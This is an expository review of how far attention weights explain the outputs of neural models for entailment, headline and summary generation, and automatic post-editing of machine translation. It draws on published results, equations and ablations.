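The small gain is understandable because much information reaches the classifier by other paths. Always answering "neutral" gives 56.7% accuracy, and Marelli and colleagues report that one team could find 86.4% of the contradictions by looking only for negative words. Yin and colleagues gave their classifier that clue directly. The second copy of the network is another such path. For the murals pair, it receives the sentences without "people", "are", "several" and "building", so the words behind the clearest matches in the figure are missing from half of the network's similarity scores.

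As with Rocktäschel and colleagues' models, comparing ABCNN-2 with a network trained without attention doesn't show how much ABCNN-2 relies on its phrase similarity matrix. Giving every phrase the same weight in the trained network would have measured that.

### Opposites with similar vectors

Even a matrix that strongly influences the sentence vectors may not indicate the entailment label. Yin and colleagues open their paper with an example of one skating rink "placed outdoors" and another "placed indoors", and argue that a model has to focus on "outdoors" and "indoors" to detect that one sentence doesn't entail the other. Their score picks out such pairs, but for the same reason that it picks out synonyms.

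Methods such as word2vec give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Attentive Convolution* (Yin and Schütze, 2017) reports a word2vec cosine similarity of about 0.7 for "inside" and "outside", but only 0.31 for "inside" and "in". If all vectors had length 1, ABCNN's formula would turn these into scores of about 0.56 and 0.46, so the cell for "inside" and "outside" would be darker.

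ABCNN-2 would then give extra weight to both "outdoors" and "indoors". Because the two words' vectors are close, this tends to make the sentence vectors more alike, and the classifier receives only the similarity of the sentence vectors from the network. It needs another source of information to tell that the words are opposites. Yin and colleagues therefore added a handcrafted feature, one of 24, that counts likely antonyms. To filter out noise, they kept only candidate pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.4, so high similarity is a sign of opposition in this feature.

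SICK has pairs similar to the murals pair that show the same thing with whole sentences. One matches a sentence about people walking outside a building that has "many murals" with "Nobody is in front of the colorful building". People rated this pair 3.6 out of 5 for relatedness, the same as the pair in the figure, but its label is neutral. Another matches "Nobody is in front of the colorful building" with "Several people are in front of a colorful building". It has a rating of 3.5 and is labeled a contradiction.

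The neutral label looks odd, as does the neutral label for people walking inside and outside such a building. *NeuralLog* (2021) found the same inconsistency elsewhere in SICK, where folding and unfolding a tortilla is neutral but playing and not playing a guitar is a contradiction. Either label can be defended, depending on whether both sentences are about the same man, which no measure of distance between word vectors could determine.

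Newer models that turn whole sentences into vectors have a similar weakness. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors. Shared words account for part of this. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that a reversed sentence usually keeps most of its words, while a restatement changes them. When the comparison was balanced for word overlap, in 29 of 36 cases reversing the meaning moved the vectors more than restating it did. The vectors therefore reflect opposition, but a single similarity score mixes it with everything else that affects similarity.

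### Learned alignment between the sentences

A network can use similar-looking opposites better if it passes on the words themselves and not just a score. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, built such a network without convolutions or LSTMs. A small trained network $F$ transforms each word vector, and the score for a pair of words is the dot product of the results. A softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which give word $a_i$ of one sentence a weighted average $\beta_i$ of the other sentence's words:

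$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j) \qquad\qquad \beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} b_j$$

A second network $G$ compares each word with its average, giving $v_i = G([a_i, \beta_i])$, and does the same in the other direction. The model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a final network uses the two sums to choose the label.

The soft alignment is the only link between the sentences until the model combines those sums. In the basic version, each column of the map represents a single word vector without context. If the weights for "outdoors" moved from "indoors" to "rink", $G$ would receive a different pair to compare. Parikh and colleagues intend the alignment to link incompatible words, such as "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" in their example, so that the comparison can detect the conflict.

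Information can still bypass the alignment in two ways. $G$ receives $a_i$ itself, so a telltale "not" in the hypothesis can influence the label whatever it is aligned with. The last network also receives both sums and could compare the sentences at that stage.

The model scored 86.3% on SNLI, or 86.8% with an added step that mixes in context from the same sentence. Both versions still missed some opposites. They predicted entailment when the premise described a woman who "closes her eyes" while playing the cello and the hypothesis said her eyes were open. Parikh and colleagues call this typical of the errors shared by all the models they compared, in which the models fail to account for one critical word. Even if the model had aligned "closes" with "open" correctly, it could still have made this error when comparing the two words.

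Yin and Schütze's attentive convolution applies the same idea to convolutional networks. For each hypothesis word, it computes a softmax-weighted average of the premise, $c_i$, and includes it in the window along with the word and its two neighbours. Yin and Schütze criticise ABCNN for passing on only matching scores, whose detail is then likely to be lost when the network sums many vectors. They compared the models on SNLI and on SciTail, which is based on science questions:

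| Model | SNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 68.7% | 65.1% |
| Convolution without attention | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| ABCNN | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| Decomposable attention | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Attentive convolution | 87.8% | 79.2% |

They also compared maps from both convolutional models by eye, but for only one sentence pair, in which a dog jumps for a Frisbee in the snow and an animal plays outside with a plastic toy. Attentive convolution linked "dog" to "animal" and linked "Frisbee" to both "plastic toy" and "playing". ABCNN gave high weights to "in the snow" and "in the cold" but, in their view, too little weight to "A dog" and "An animal".

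The design of attentive convolution is better evidence than the visualization. Its classifier receives only the hypothesis vectors, so information about the premise can reach it only through the averages $c_i$. Its 19-point gain over the hypothesis-only network on SNLI therefore depends on those averages. But equal weights would also pass on some information about the premise, so the gain doesn't show that the link between "dog" and "animal" affected the label.

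## Summarization of sentences into headlines

A headline generator produces words one at a time, as a translation model does, so each output word has a set of attention weights to plot. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) applied Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model to this task and noted that the almost one-to-one word alignment found in translation is "less obvious" in summarization. A headline leaves out most of the sentence it summarizes, so many source words have no counterpart in it, and a reader has less to check the attention map against.

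### A language model plus a weighted average

In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) trained a network to write a news article's headline from its first sentence. They used about 4 million pairs, averaging 31.3 words per sentence and 8.3 per headline, and removed pairs whose sentence and headline shared no content words.

The network has two parts. A language model predicts the next word of the headline, $y_{i+1}$, from the last five words, whose vectors it joins into one long vector $\tilde{y}_c$. An encoder condenses the source sentence $x$ into a single vector. Each part gives a score to every word in the vocabulary, and the network adds the two scores before it turns them into probabilities:

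$$p(y_{i+1} \mid y_c, x) \propto \exp\big(Vh + W\,\mathrm{enc}(x, y_c)\big) \qquad\qquad h = \tanh(U\tilde{y}_c)$$

The encoder with attention works as follows:

$$\alpha_j \propto \exp(\tilde{x}_j^\top P\,\tilde{y}'_c) \qquad \bar{x}_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=j-Q}^{j+Q} \tilde{x}_q \qquad \mathrm{enc}(x, y_c) = \sum_j \alpha_j \bar{x}_j$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is the vector of source word $j$, $\tilde{y}'_c$ holds a second set of vectors for the last five headline words, and the trained matrix $P$ determines how well the two match. The weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies $\bar{x}_j$, a blend of the word with its neighbours, rather than the word's own vector. Since $Q$ is 2, the blend covers two words on either side. The model has no recurrent network, so this blend is the only context a source position carries.

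### "russia calls for joint front against terrorism"

The one attention map in Rush and colleagues' paper is for a sentence that begins "russian defense minister ivanov called sunday for the creation of a joint front" and ends "for combating global terrorism". The network's headline was "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". Rush and colleagues point out that the network dropped "the creation of", generalized "russian defense minister" to "russia", and paraphrased "for combating" as "against".

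The map has the headline along the top and the source sentence down the side, so the weights in each column add up to 1. Compression should leave some rows pale, generalization should spread a column's weight over several source words, and paraphrase should link words that look nothing alike. But a reader can find all three edits by comparing the two sentences. The map adds evidence that the network links the corresponding words, but the equations limit how much of the headline those links can explain.

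The network computes the weights from the source and the headline so far, before it scores any candidate for the next word, so all the candidates share the same weights. If "terrorism" and "terror" are both candidates to follow "against", the weights help determine the input to both scores, but they can't explain why one word scored higher. The caption makes the labels even harder to interpret because it describes each column as the distribution over the input "after generating each word". Taken literally, this means the column under "front" holds the weights that the network used to choose "against".

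Blending also makes the rows ambiguous. A weight on "russian" also brings in "defense" and "minister", so the map can't show whether "russia" came from the adjective alone or from the whole title. A pale row for "creation" doesn't mean that the word had no influence, because any weight on "for", two words earlier, adds "creation" to the average at the same strength as "for".

The language model can make a headline word likely without using the source sentence. Its score, $Vh$, depends only on the previous five words of the headline, and in news text "joint front against" may already make "terrorism" likely. Rush and colleagues published only the attention weights. Because the network adds the language model's score to the encoder's, they could also have printed both scores for each headline word, which would have shown directly how much the source contributed.

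### What the weights add

They did compare whole models, using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i)\Big)$$

A model that gave 50 words an equal chance at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 50. Lower is better. On headlines held back from training, the results were:

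| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Counts of short word sequences, no input | 183.2 |
| Neural language model, no input | 145.9 |
| With the input, fixed uniform weights | 43.6 |
| With the input, convolution instead of attention | 35.9 |
| With the input, learned attention | 27.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the input at all. On a logarithmic scale, the step from no input to uniform weights accounts for about 72% of the drop from 145.9 to 27.1. With uniform weights, the encoder produces the same plain average of the source words at every step, which gives the language model a rough indication of the words in the sentence. This helps a great deal because a headline in the training data shares an average of 4.6 distinct words with its source.

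The uniform version gives every source word the same weight, so its attention map would be an even grey, yet the source strongly affects its output. Rush and colleagues note that this version can still separate content words from stop words. It can do so through the word vectors, for instance by giving "the" a vector that barely changes any score, so words with equal weights can differ in their influence on the output.

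Learned attention lowers perplexity from 43.6 to 27.1, but the two models differ in more than their weights. The attention model also blends neighbouring words, has additional trained parameters, and learned all its word vectors together with the attention. Blending would help little without unequal weights, because averaging the blends equally gives nearly the same result as averaging the words equally. The convolutional encoder, which has no attention weights, still achieved about half of the improvement. Replacing the trained model's attention weights with uniform ones would have measured how much it relied on them.

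An average over all words also hides differences between them. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) examined single words in the output of BART, a transformer trained on general text before it learns to summarize. For each word, they compared the full summarizer's predictions with those of two models that received no article, the same summarizer and the original BART without summarization training. On XSum, a dataset of very short news summaries, both models came close to the full summarizer's predictions for 17.6% of the words, and neither did for 69.6%.

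Prepositions and determiners made up about half of the words that the models could predict without the source article, but the group also included parts of names. Once the summary contained "Sadiq", for example, all the models gave "Khan" a probability of about 0.99. Attention weights at that step would still add up to 1 over the article, and a reader would probably look there for the source of "Khan". Xu and Durrett admit that the full model might still use the article internally in such cases, since their test shows only that it wouldn't need to.

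### Who warned whom

Some of the generated headlines that Rush and colleagues show are wrong. In one source sentence, the White House warns Iran of possible new sanctions after the UN's nuclear watchdog reported on Iranian nuclear work. The network's headline was "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work", which has Iran giving the warning instead of receiving it.

No map has been published for this headline, but the equations show that one could not have revealed the reversal. A source word's score depends on the word itself and the headline so far, not on the word's position. If "iran" and "the white house" swapped places in the source, every word would keep the same weight at each step of the same headline. A dark cell joining "iran" to "iran" would look right with either source order.

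Word order can affect the output only through the blends of neighboring words, which preserve little of it. The blend around "iran" covers "thursday warned iran of possible" and would be identical with those five words in any order. An attention map could show that "white house" received almost no weight while the network was choosing a subject. That would be a useful clue to why the headline omits "white house", but not to why the network chose "iran" as the subject.

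A second version of the system wrote "un nuclear watchdog warns iran of possible new sanctions", which is also wrong. This version adds a bonus to the score for words that occur in the source and for two- and three-word sequences that match it. The bonus is another path that bypasses attention, and it favours combining source phrases whether or not the result is true.

Later systems made similar mistakes. Nallapati and colleagues' network summarized a report that broccoli sprouts contain a chemical that kills harmful bacteria as "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria". The transformer in Krantz and Kalita's *Abstractive Summarization Using Attentive Neural Techniques* (2018) wrote "asian games organizers say sports complex will not be completed on time" when the organizers had dismissed reports saying so. Krantz and Kalita blame attention heads (the separate attention computations that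 run side by side in a transformer) for attending to the wrong words, but they show no map and report no test. The source does contain "not", in the claim that the organizers rejected. Weight on "not" would therefore look correct, even though the headline is wrong because it leaves out the rejection.

Removing parts of the input can reveal more about such errors. In one of Xu and Durrett's examples, the rider Charlotte Dujardin said that the next Olympics would be her horse's last, but BART wrote that Dujardin was retiring. Xu and Durrett gave the model one sentence of the article at a time, then pairs of sentences. No single sentence made the model's next word likely, but the sentence about the horse's last Olympics did so when combined with one about the gold medals Dujardin and the horse had won. This identifies the sentences behind the false statement but doesn't explain why the summary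 left out the horse.

### Predicting the source word

Attention maps from recurrent headline generators can fail to show even which source words correspond to which headline words. In *Source-side Prediction for Neural Headline Generation*, Kiyono, Takase and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention on 3.8 million sentence-headline pairs. In their maps, most of the attention fell on the end of the source sentence. The largest weight for the headline word "vote" was on the full stop, as it was for "tokyo", "end" and "welcomes" in other examples.

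They added a module that predicts a source word at every step. It uses the decoder's final vector $z_j$, from which the network also predicts the headline word:

$$q_j = \mathrm{softmax}(W_q z_j + b_q)$$

The result, $q_j$, is a probability for every word in the source vocabulary. The training data did not mark which source word corresponded to which headline word, so Kiyono and colleagues trained the module on total word counts. They padded each headline to the length of its source, which lets source words that the headline leaves out pair with the padding. They then summed the predictions over all the steps and penalized the squared difference between this sum and the actual word counts of the source.

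The comparison of the two kinds of alignment used source sentences and their real headlines as input to both models. Each headline word was aligned with the source word that had the largest attention weight in the ordinary model, and with the word that had the highest predicted probability in the model with the module. The module paired "vote" with "election" and "welcomes" with "welcomed". It also matched "tokyo stocks end higher" word for word with "tokyo stocks closed higher" and paired unneeded words such as "tuesday" with padding.

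Kiyono and colleagues then ran 500 randomly chosen pairs through the model with the module and listed some of the matches, including "quake" with "earthquake", "dead" with "killed" and "aircraft" with "planes". They did not report what share of the matches was correct or run the sample through the ordinary model. The comparison with attention is therefore based on four printed examples, which are good evidence that the module can recover sensible pairs but don't show how often it does.

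The module also improved the headlines slightly, raising ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written reference, from 45.74 to 46.18. However, the module is an extra output of the network, and Kiyono and colleagues could switch it off when generating headlines without changing a word. Its alignment indicates that $z_j$ contains information about "election" when the network predicts "vote", but it doesn't show that this information led to the prediction.

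The weight on the full stop may accurately show where the decoder's average came from. In this network, the state at the full stop includes the result of a left-to-right pass over the entire sentence, so it can carry information about the election. That fits Mohankumar and colleagues' suggestion that attention to punctuation can be attention to a summary. In Rush and colleagues' network, each position covers at most five words, so the full stop could not have carried a summary of the whole sentence.

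### When attention copies words

Ordinary headline generators can't produce a name that is missing from their vocabulary. Nallapati and colleagues added a switch that chooses at each step between generating a word and pointing to a position in the source. The attention weights serve as the pointing probabilities. During training, whenever a summary word was outside the vocabulary, they supplied its correct source position, using the first occurrence if the word appeared more than once. Attention for these words is therefore partly directly supervised, unlike in the models described so far.

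See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, combined generating and copying instead of switching between them. Their pointer-generator network summarizes whole news articles in several sentences. At each step it computes attention weights $a_i$ in the same way as the 2014 translation model, along with a number $p_{\text{gen}}$ between 0 and 1, and gives each word $w$ the probability

$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{copy}}(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} a_i$$

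Here $x_i$ is the article's word at position $i$, so $P_{\text{copy}}(w)$ is the sum of the weights on every occurrence of $w$. Suppose "thwart" occurs once and has a weight of 0.6. Copying then contributes about 0.5 to the word's probability if $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.17, but only 0.06 if $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.9.

For copied words, this comes close to making attention weights faithful by construction, because moving weight from one word to another changes their probabilities by a known amount. Readers still need $p_{\text{gen}}$ to interpret an attention map, since the same dark cell can account for half of a word's probability or for almost none. The weights also affect $p_{\text{gen}}$ and $P_{\text{vocab}}$, which the network computes using an attention-weighted average, and this second effect is as hard to trace as in any other model. The formula also doesn't explain why the weights fell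 on "thwart", because it takes them as given.

The network relied heavily on copying. The mean of $p_{\text{gen}}$ was about 0.53 at the end of training but 0.17 on test articles, and the final version copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries. See and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of the reference summary at test time, since it guides the network word by word during training. In *Point-less*, Boutkan (2019) suggests that learning to copy early in training also contributes, because it leaves the generating part undertrained.

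Copying prevented some errors. A version of the network without it generated a summary in which Nigeria's new government was confident of being able to "destabilize nigeria's economy", where the article had "thwart criminals". The pointer-generator reproduced the rare word "thwart" correctly. But it also wrongly joined accurately copied phrases into the claim that the president planned to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". The article mentions the northeast only in connection with violence.

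*Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) traces factual errors in such summaries to wrong transitions of attention between parts of an article. The corruption sentence fits this account, and a map of copying weights could show the jump, which it could not do for the Iran headline. However, $p_{\text{gen}}$ tends to be highest where the network joins two fragments, so the weights have the least direct effect on the output where the error begins.

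See and colleagues' summaries often repeated phrases, so they also added a training penalty for attending to words that had already received attention. This nearly eliminated the repetition and raised ROUGE-1 from 36.44 to 39.53. The change is good evidence that the attention weights affect the network's output. But when a map from this version shows attention moving steadily through an article without going back, part of the pattern comes from the penalty.

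### Heads in transformer summarizers

A transformer has many sets of attention weights at each step, and an author can choose which to print. In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) studied a summarizer with four encoder layers and four decoder layers, each with eight heads. One decoder head seemed to pick out locations, highlighting place names in an article about Iran's nuclear programme. But a head that had seemed to specialize in names did not focus on them in an article about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong.

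The researchers measured the heads over about a thousand articles instead of relying on chosen examples. The head most focused on names of people, places and organizations gave them about 30% of its attention. That is three times their 10% share of the words, but most of the head's attention went elsewhere. When the researchers retrained the same network from different random starting values, no head focused on locations appeared.

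In a follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues switched off one head at a time. Apart from the head that copies words, which works like See and colleagues' pointer, no head made a statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1. They then trained the network to shut down as many heads as it could. It shut down 34 of 64, including the location head, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. It kept all the heads that attend to neighbouring positions.

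These results are evidence against the location head being the source of the place names in a summary, but ROUGE is a coarse measure for this purpose. The two networks with different starting values had nearly the same average ROUGE-1, 38.76 and 38.81, yet their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average. The average can therefore stay the same even when many summaries change. Other heads may also perform the same function as the removed head. In the earlier paper, Baan and colleagues suggested that future work test the head's role more directly by redirecting a location head to people and checking whether people replaced places in the summary.

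Baan and colleagues also replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The heads became more specialized, and nine now made a significant difference when removed, which might suggest that the maps had become more informative. But when they again trained the network to shut down heads, it could do without 43 of the 64, and one of the few remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

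Changing many heads together has a clearer effect. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) blocked BART's decoder heads from attending to any article words except those that matched the reference summary. As a baseline for each head, they spread its attention evenly over the article. ROUGE-1 improved most when they restricted heads in the top layer, and the best result came from restricting 15 of that layer's 16 heads. Top-layer heads also tended to attend to the word that BART was about to write, while lower heads attended more to other important words. An attention map from the top layer is therefore a better guide to which words BART copies than a map from a lower layer.

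The reference summary reveals which words matter, so Cao and Wang also trained a separate model to predict them. Using these predictions raised ROUGE-1 from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/Daily Mail, the collection of news articles that See and colleagues had used. Three judges compared 50 pairs of summaries. They found the version with restricted attention more informative in 36.0% of ratings and less informative in 19.3%, with the rest tied. For accuracy, 82.7% of ratings were ties. Directing attention to the right words thus changed what the summaries covered but did not make them noticeably more faithful to the article.

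Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, found the words that BART needed more reliably than attention did. For the summary words that depended on the article, Xu and Durrett ranked the article's words by top-layer attention and by several other methods, including gradient-based ones, then showed the model only the top-ranked words or masked them.

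## Automatic post-editing of machine translation

An automatic post-editor takes a source sentence and a machine translation of it, and produces a corrected translation. It learns from triplets of a source sentence, its machine translation and a human editor's correction. Editors usually keep most of the machine translation's words, so a model can do much of the job by copying. An attention map might therefore show when the model copies the translation and when it draws on the source.

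Some translation errors cannot be detected without the source text. The thesis *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example of "mein Haus", which is correct German for "my house" but a poor translation of "my home". A post-editor given only the German would have no basis for changing it.

### One softmax for two inputs

A common design has one encoder and one attention mechanism for each input. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2017), in *An Exploration of Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Architectures for Automatic Post-Editing*, call this dual attention. At output step $i$, the model computes one weighted average of the source's hidden states and another of the translation's, then joins the two vectors end to end:

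$$c_i^{src} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{src} h_j^{src} \qquad c_i^{mt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{mt} h_j^{mt} \qquad c_i = [c_i^{mt};\, c_i^{src}]$$

The attention weights over the source and those over the machine translation each add up to 1, so they can't show which input matters more. Suppose the source has two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, and the translation has two with scores of 3 and 1. Both softmaxes give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, although the translation's scores are higher. *Attention Strategies for Multi-Source Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Libovický and Helcl, 2017) points out that this design leaves later layers to combine the inputs, where the balance between them is only implicit.

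Jauregi Unanue, Zare Borzeshi and Piccardi (2018), in *A Shared Attention Mechanism for Interpretation of Neural Automatic Post-Editing Systems*, kept the two encoders but used a single softmax. They list the hidden states of the $N$ source tokens first and those of the $M$ translation tokens after them, as if one encoder had produced them all:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N+M} \exp(e_{im})} \qquad\qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N+M} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

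With the same four scores, the source tokens now get 0.24 and 0.03 and the translation tokens get 0.64 and 0.09, so the source's share is 0.27 and the translation's is 0.73. These shares can be compared because they are parts of one total.

Libovický and Helcl had already proposed a joint softmax, which they called flat attention. Their version multiplies each hidden state by a trained projection matrix, with a different matrix for each encoder $k$:

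$$c_i = \sum_k \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(k)}\, U^{(k)} h_j^{(k)}$$

The matrices let a model combine vectors of different kinds, such as text and image vectors, but they can also counteract the weights. If the source's matrix shrank every source vector to a tenth of its length, the source could add less to the average with 0.8 of the weight than the translation with 0.2. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues left the matrices out for this reason. Even without them, the hidden states can differ in length, so the weights reflect each input's contribution only approximately.

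The simpler model also performed much better. With the matrices, BLEU on the test set was only 53.59, which Jauregi Unanue and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The matrices did not hurt performance this way in Libovický and Helcl's own post-editing experiments, where flat attention did about as well as joining separate averages. However, their model predicted edit operations instead of words, and edit operations may be easier to learn from little data.

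### More data than human editors supplied

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues trained on 23,000 real English–German triplets from information technology texts. They added 500,000 artificial ones, made with a method that Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz had developed for an earlier system. The method takes a German sentence as the corrected version. One translation program turns it into English to produce the source, and another turns that English back into German to produce the translation to correct.

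They repeated the real triplets ten times to balance the mixture, but about two thirds of the training examples were still artificial. The results on 2,000 test sentences depended heavily on this extra data:

| System | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | 62.49 | 24.48 |
| Shared attention, 11,000 real triplets | 43.05 | 41.58 |
| Shared attention, 23,000 real triplets | 57.14 | 30.23 |
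| Shared attention, with 500,000 artificial triplets | 66.21 | 22.60 |

Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the human version, per 100 words of the human version, so lower is better. Without the artificial data, the post-editor made the translations worse. The final model improved them, but there was no version without the source to compare it with, so the scores don't show how much the source helped.

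### Four maps

The published maps have the words of both inputs along one side and the output along the other. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues chose four test sentences as notable cases:

- In a nearly correct translation, the first word, "Wählen", and the last, "Längsschnitte", were wrong. At these two places the weight moved to the English "click" and "Select Profiles". The output matched the human correction exactly.
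- In a poor translation, almost all the weight was on the English sentence. The output was better than the machine translation but differed from the human version.
- In a correct translation, the weight followed the German word by word, and the model passed the sentence on unchanged.
- In another largely incorrect translation, the weight was scattered over both inputs and the model failed to correct the sentence.

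They conclude from such cases that attention shifts to the source when the translation is wrong, and that the weights help to show "which inputs drive the predictions". The first sentence fits this well, since the weight moves only at the two wrong words. But the second and fourth sentences were both poorly translated, and attention settled on the source in only one. The shift may therefore indicate that the model has found a correction rather than detected an error.

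The equations also limit what the model can detect. Each token's score depends only on its own hidden state and the decoder's state, and each encoder processes only its own sentence, so the model can't compare "Haus" directly with "home" when it computes the weights. It could learn that this translation program often gets "Wählen" wrong, or detect ungrammatical German, without using the English. To detect a fluent mistranslation, it would have to rely on whatever information from both sentences was already in the decoder's state.

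*Learning to Copy for Automatic Post-Editing* (2019) criticises separate encoders for this reason and joins the sentences before encoding them. This should help the model find mismatches, but it makes an attention map harder to interpret, because a hidden state labelled with an English word can contain information about the German. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues' model avoids this particular problem because it computes the vector for each source token only from the source.

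### Counting steps over the test set

They also summarized the whole test set, adding up the source weights at each output step:

$$\alpha_i^{src} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}$$

A step counted as focused on the source if this share was above 0.6, and as focused on the translation if it was below 0.4, which left more than 0.6 for the translation. Steps in between counted as focused on both. By this measure, 23% of steps focused on the source, 45% on the translation and 31% on both. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues take the 23% as confirmation that the source is useful.

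The count is a useful addition to the four chosen examples, but sentence length alone can change it. Suppose the model spreads its attention evenly over 10 source tokens and 20 translation tokens. The translation's share is then 20/30, or 0.67, so the step counts as focused on the translation even though every token receives the same weight. With even weights, this happens whenever the translation has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the source.

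A smaller difference in length also matters when attention is partly spread out. Suppose there are 12 source tokens and 15 translation tokens, and the model puts 0.2 of the weight on one translation token and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over all the tokens. The translation's share is 0.64, above the threshold of 0.6, so the step counts as translation. If the 0.2 goes to a source token instead, the source's share is only 0.56, and the step counts as both. Comparing the source's share with $N/(N+M)$, its share under even weights, would remove this bias. The bias doesn't affect steps with nearly all their weight on one token. The threshold is also arbitrary, as Jauregi Unanue and colleagues say, and they report no other.

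The 23% is close to the test set's edit rate of 24.48, but this does not show that the model attends to the source wherever an edit is needed. The two figures could agree even if the source-focused steps fell mostly on correct words. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues could have settled this by using the human corrections to report the source's share separately for words the editor kept and words the editor changed, but they did not report this breakdown.

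### Replacing an input

Even a clear difference between the groups would only be a correlation. To test whether an error causes the shift, one could replace a word in a correct machine translation with a wrong one, leaving the source unchanged. If attention responds to errors, the source's share of attention should rise at that word and fall again when the correct word is restored.

To test whether the output depends on the source, one would change the source instead. In the first of the four sentences, replacing "click" with another verb should change the German verb but not the words that the model copied from the translation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes that when a language model judges a translation, the source must determine the judgement if it conflicts with the reference translation, so supplying the source isn't enough.

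Jauregi Unanue and colleagues report neither test, and nobody appears to have published one for a post-editor with shared attention. The closest experiment is on translation from several languages at once. Libovický, Helcl and Mareček (2018), in *Input Combination Strategies for Multi-Source Transformer Decoder*, gave transformers the same sentence in English, German, French and Spanish and trained them to translate it into Czech. They then replaced one of the four inputs with a random sentence and measured BLEU:

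| Attention design | All inputs correct | Random English | Random German | Random French | Random Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial (one input after another) | 20.5 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Parallel (separate averages, added) | 20.5 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| Flat (one softmax) | 20.4 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Hierarchical (a second attention over the averages) | 19.4 | 4.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 15.3 |

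With flat attention, a wrong English sentence destroyed the translation even though the other three inputs were correct, and the attention weights favoured English. In the parallel model, Spanish received almost no attention, and replacing it made little difference. In these two cases the weights were a good guide to which input mattered. They were less helpful for the serial design, where they suggested that the model used all four languages, but replacing English lowered the score by 12.4 points and replacing any other language lowered it by at most 2.1.

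Replacing the English sentence with a random one is a harsher test than removing it, because a random sentence can add misleading information as well as take away useful information. The drop therefore probably overstates how much the model depends on the English, but it still shows that the English strongly affects the output.

### Post-editors with and without the source

For post-editing, the best evidence that the source matters comes from comparing separately trained models. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz trained several models on about 5 million triplets, most of them artificial. Some received only the machine translation, and others also received the source.

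They also tried hard attention, in which the decoder attends to one hidden state of the machine translation at a time, starting from the left. The model moves its attention one position to the right by outputting a special step symbol. To make training examples, a program finds the longest sequence of words that the machine translation and the human version share. It turns each kept word into a step followed by the word, each deleted word into a step alone, and each inserted word into the word without a step.

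| Model | Inputs | TER | Edits per 100 words to the machine translation | Sentences improved | Sentences made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | | 24.76 | 0 | | |
| Soft attention | Translation | 22.27 | 12.01 | 871 | 399 |
| Hard attention | Translation | 22.72 | 9.48 | 783 | 362 |
| Hard and soft attention | Translation | 22.10 | 11.57 | 897 | 371 |
| Dual soft attention | Both | 20.69 | 15.98 | 1,020 | 379 |
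| Dual soft and hard attention | Both | 20.87 | 13.62 | 1,044 | 388 |

Without the source, the soft-attention model reduced TER about three fifths as much as dual attention did with it, so a post-editor can evidently fix many errors from the German alone. With the source, the model made more changes, improved 149 more of the 2,000 test sentences, and made slightly fewer worse. Models with hard attention made fewer changes than their counterparts without it. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz call this greater faithfulness, by which they mean faithfulness to the machine translation, not the faithfulness of an explanation.

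In one example, the English source was "Select a shortcut set in the Set menu", and the machine translation had rendered the menu's name as the verb "festlegen". The three models without the source removed the verb but left the menu without a name, while the two models with the source restored the name as "Satz". This comparison is stronger evidence that the output depends on the source than a dark cell in an attention plot, though it doesn't identify the source word responsible.

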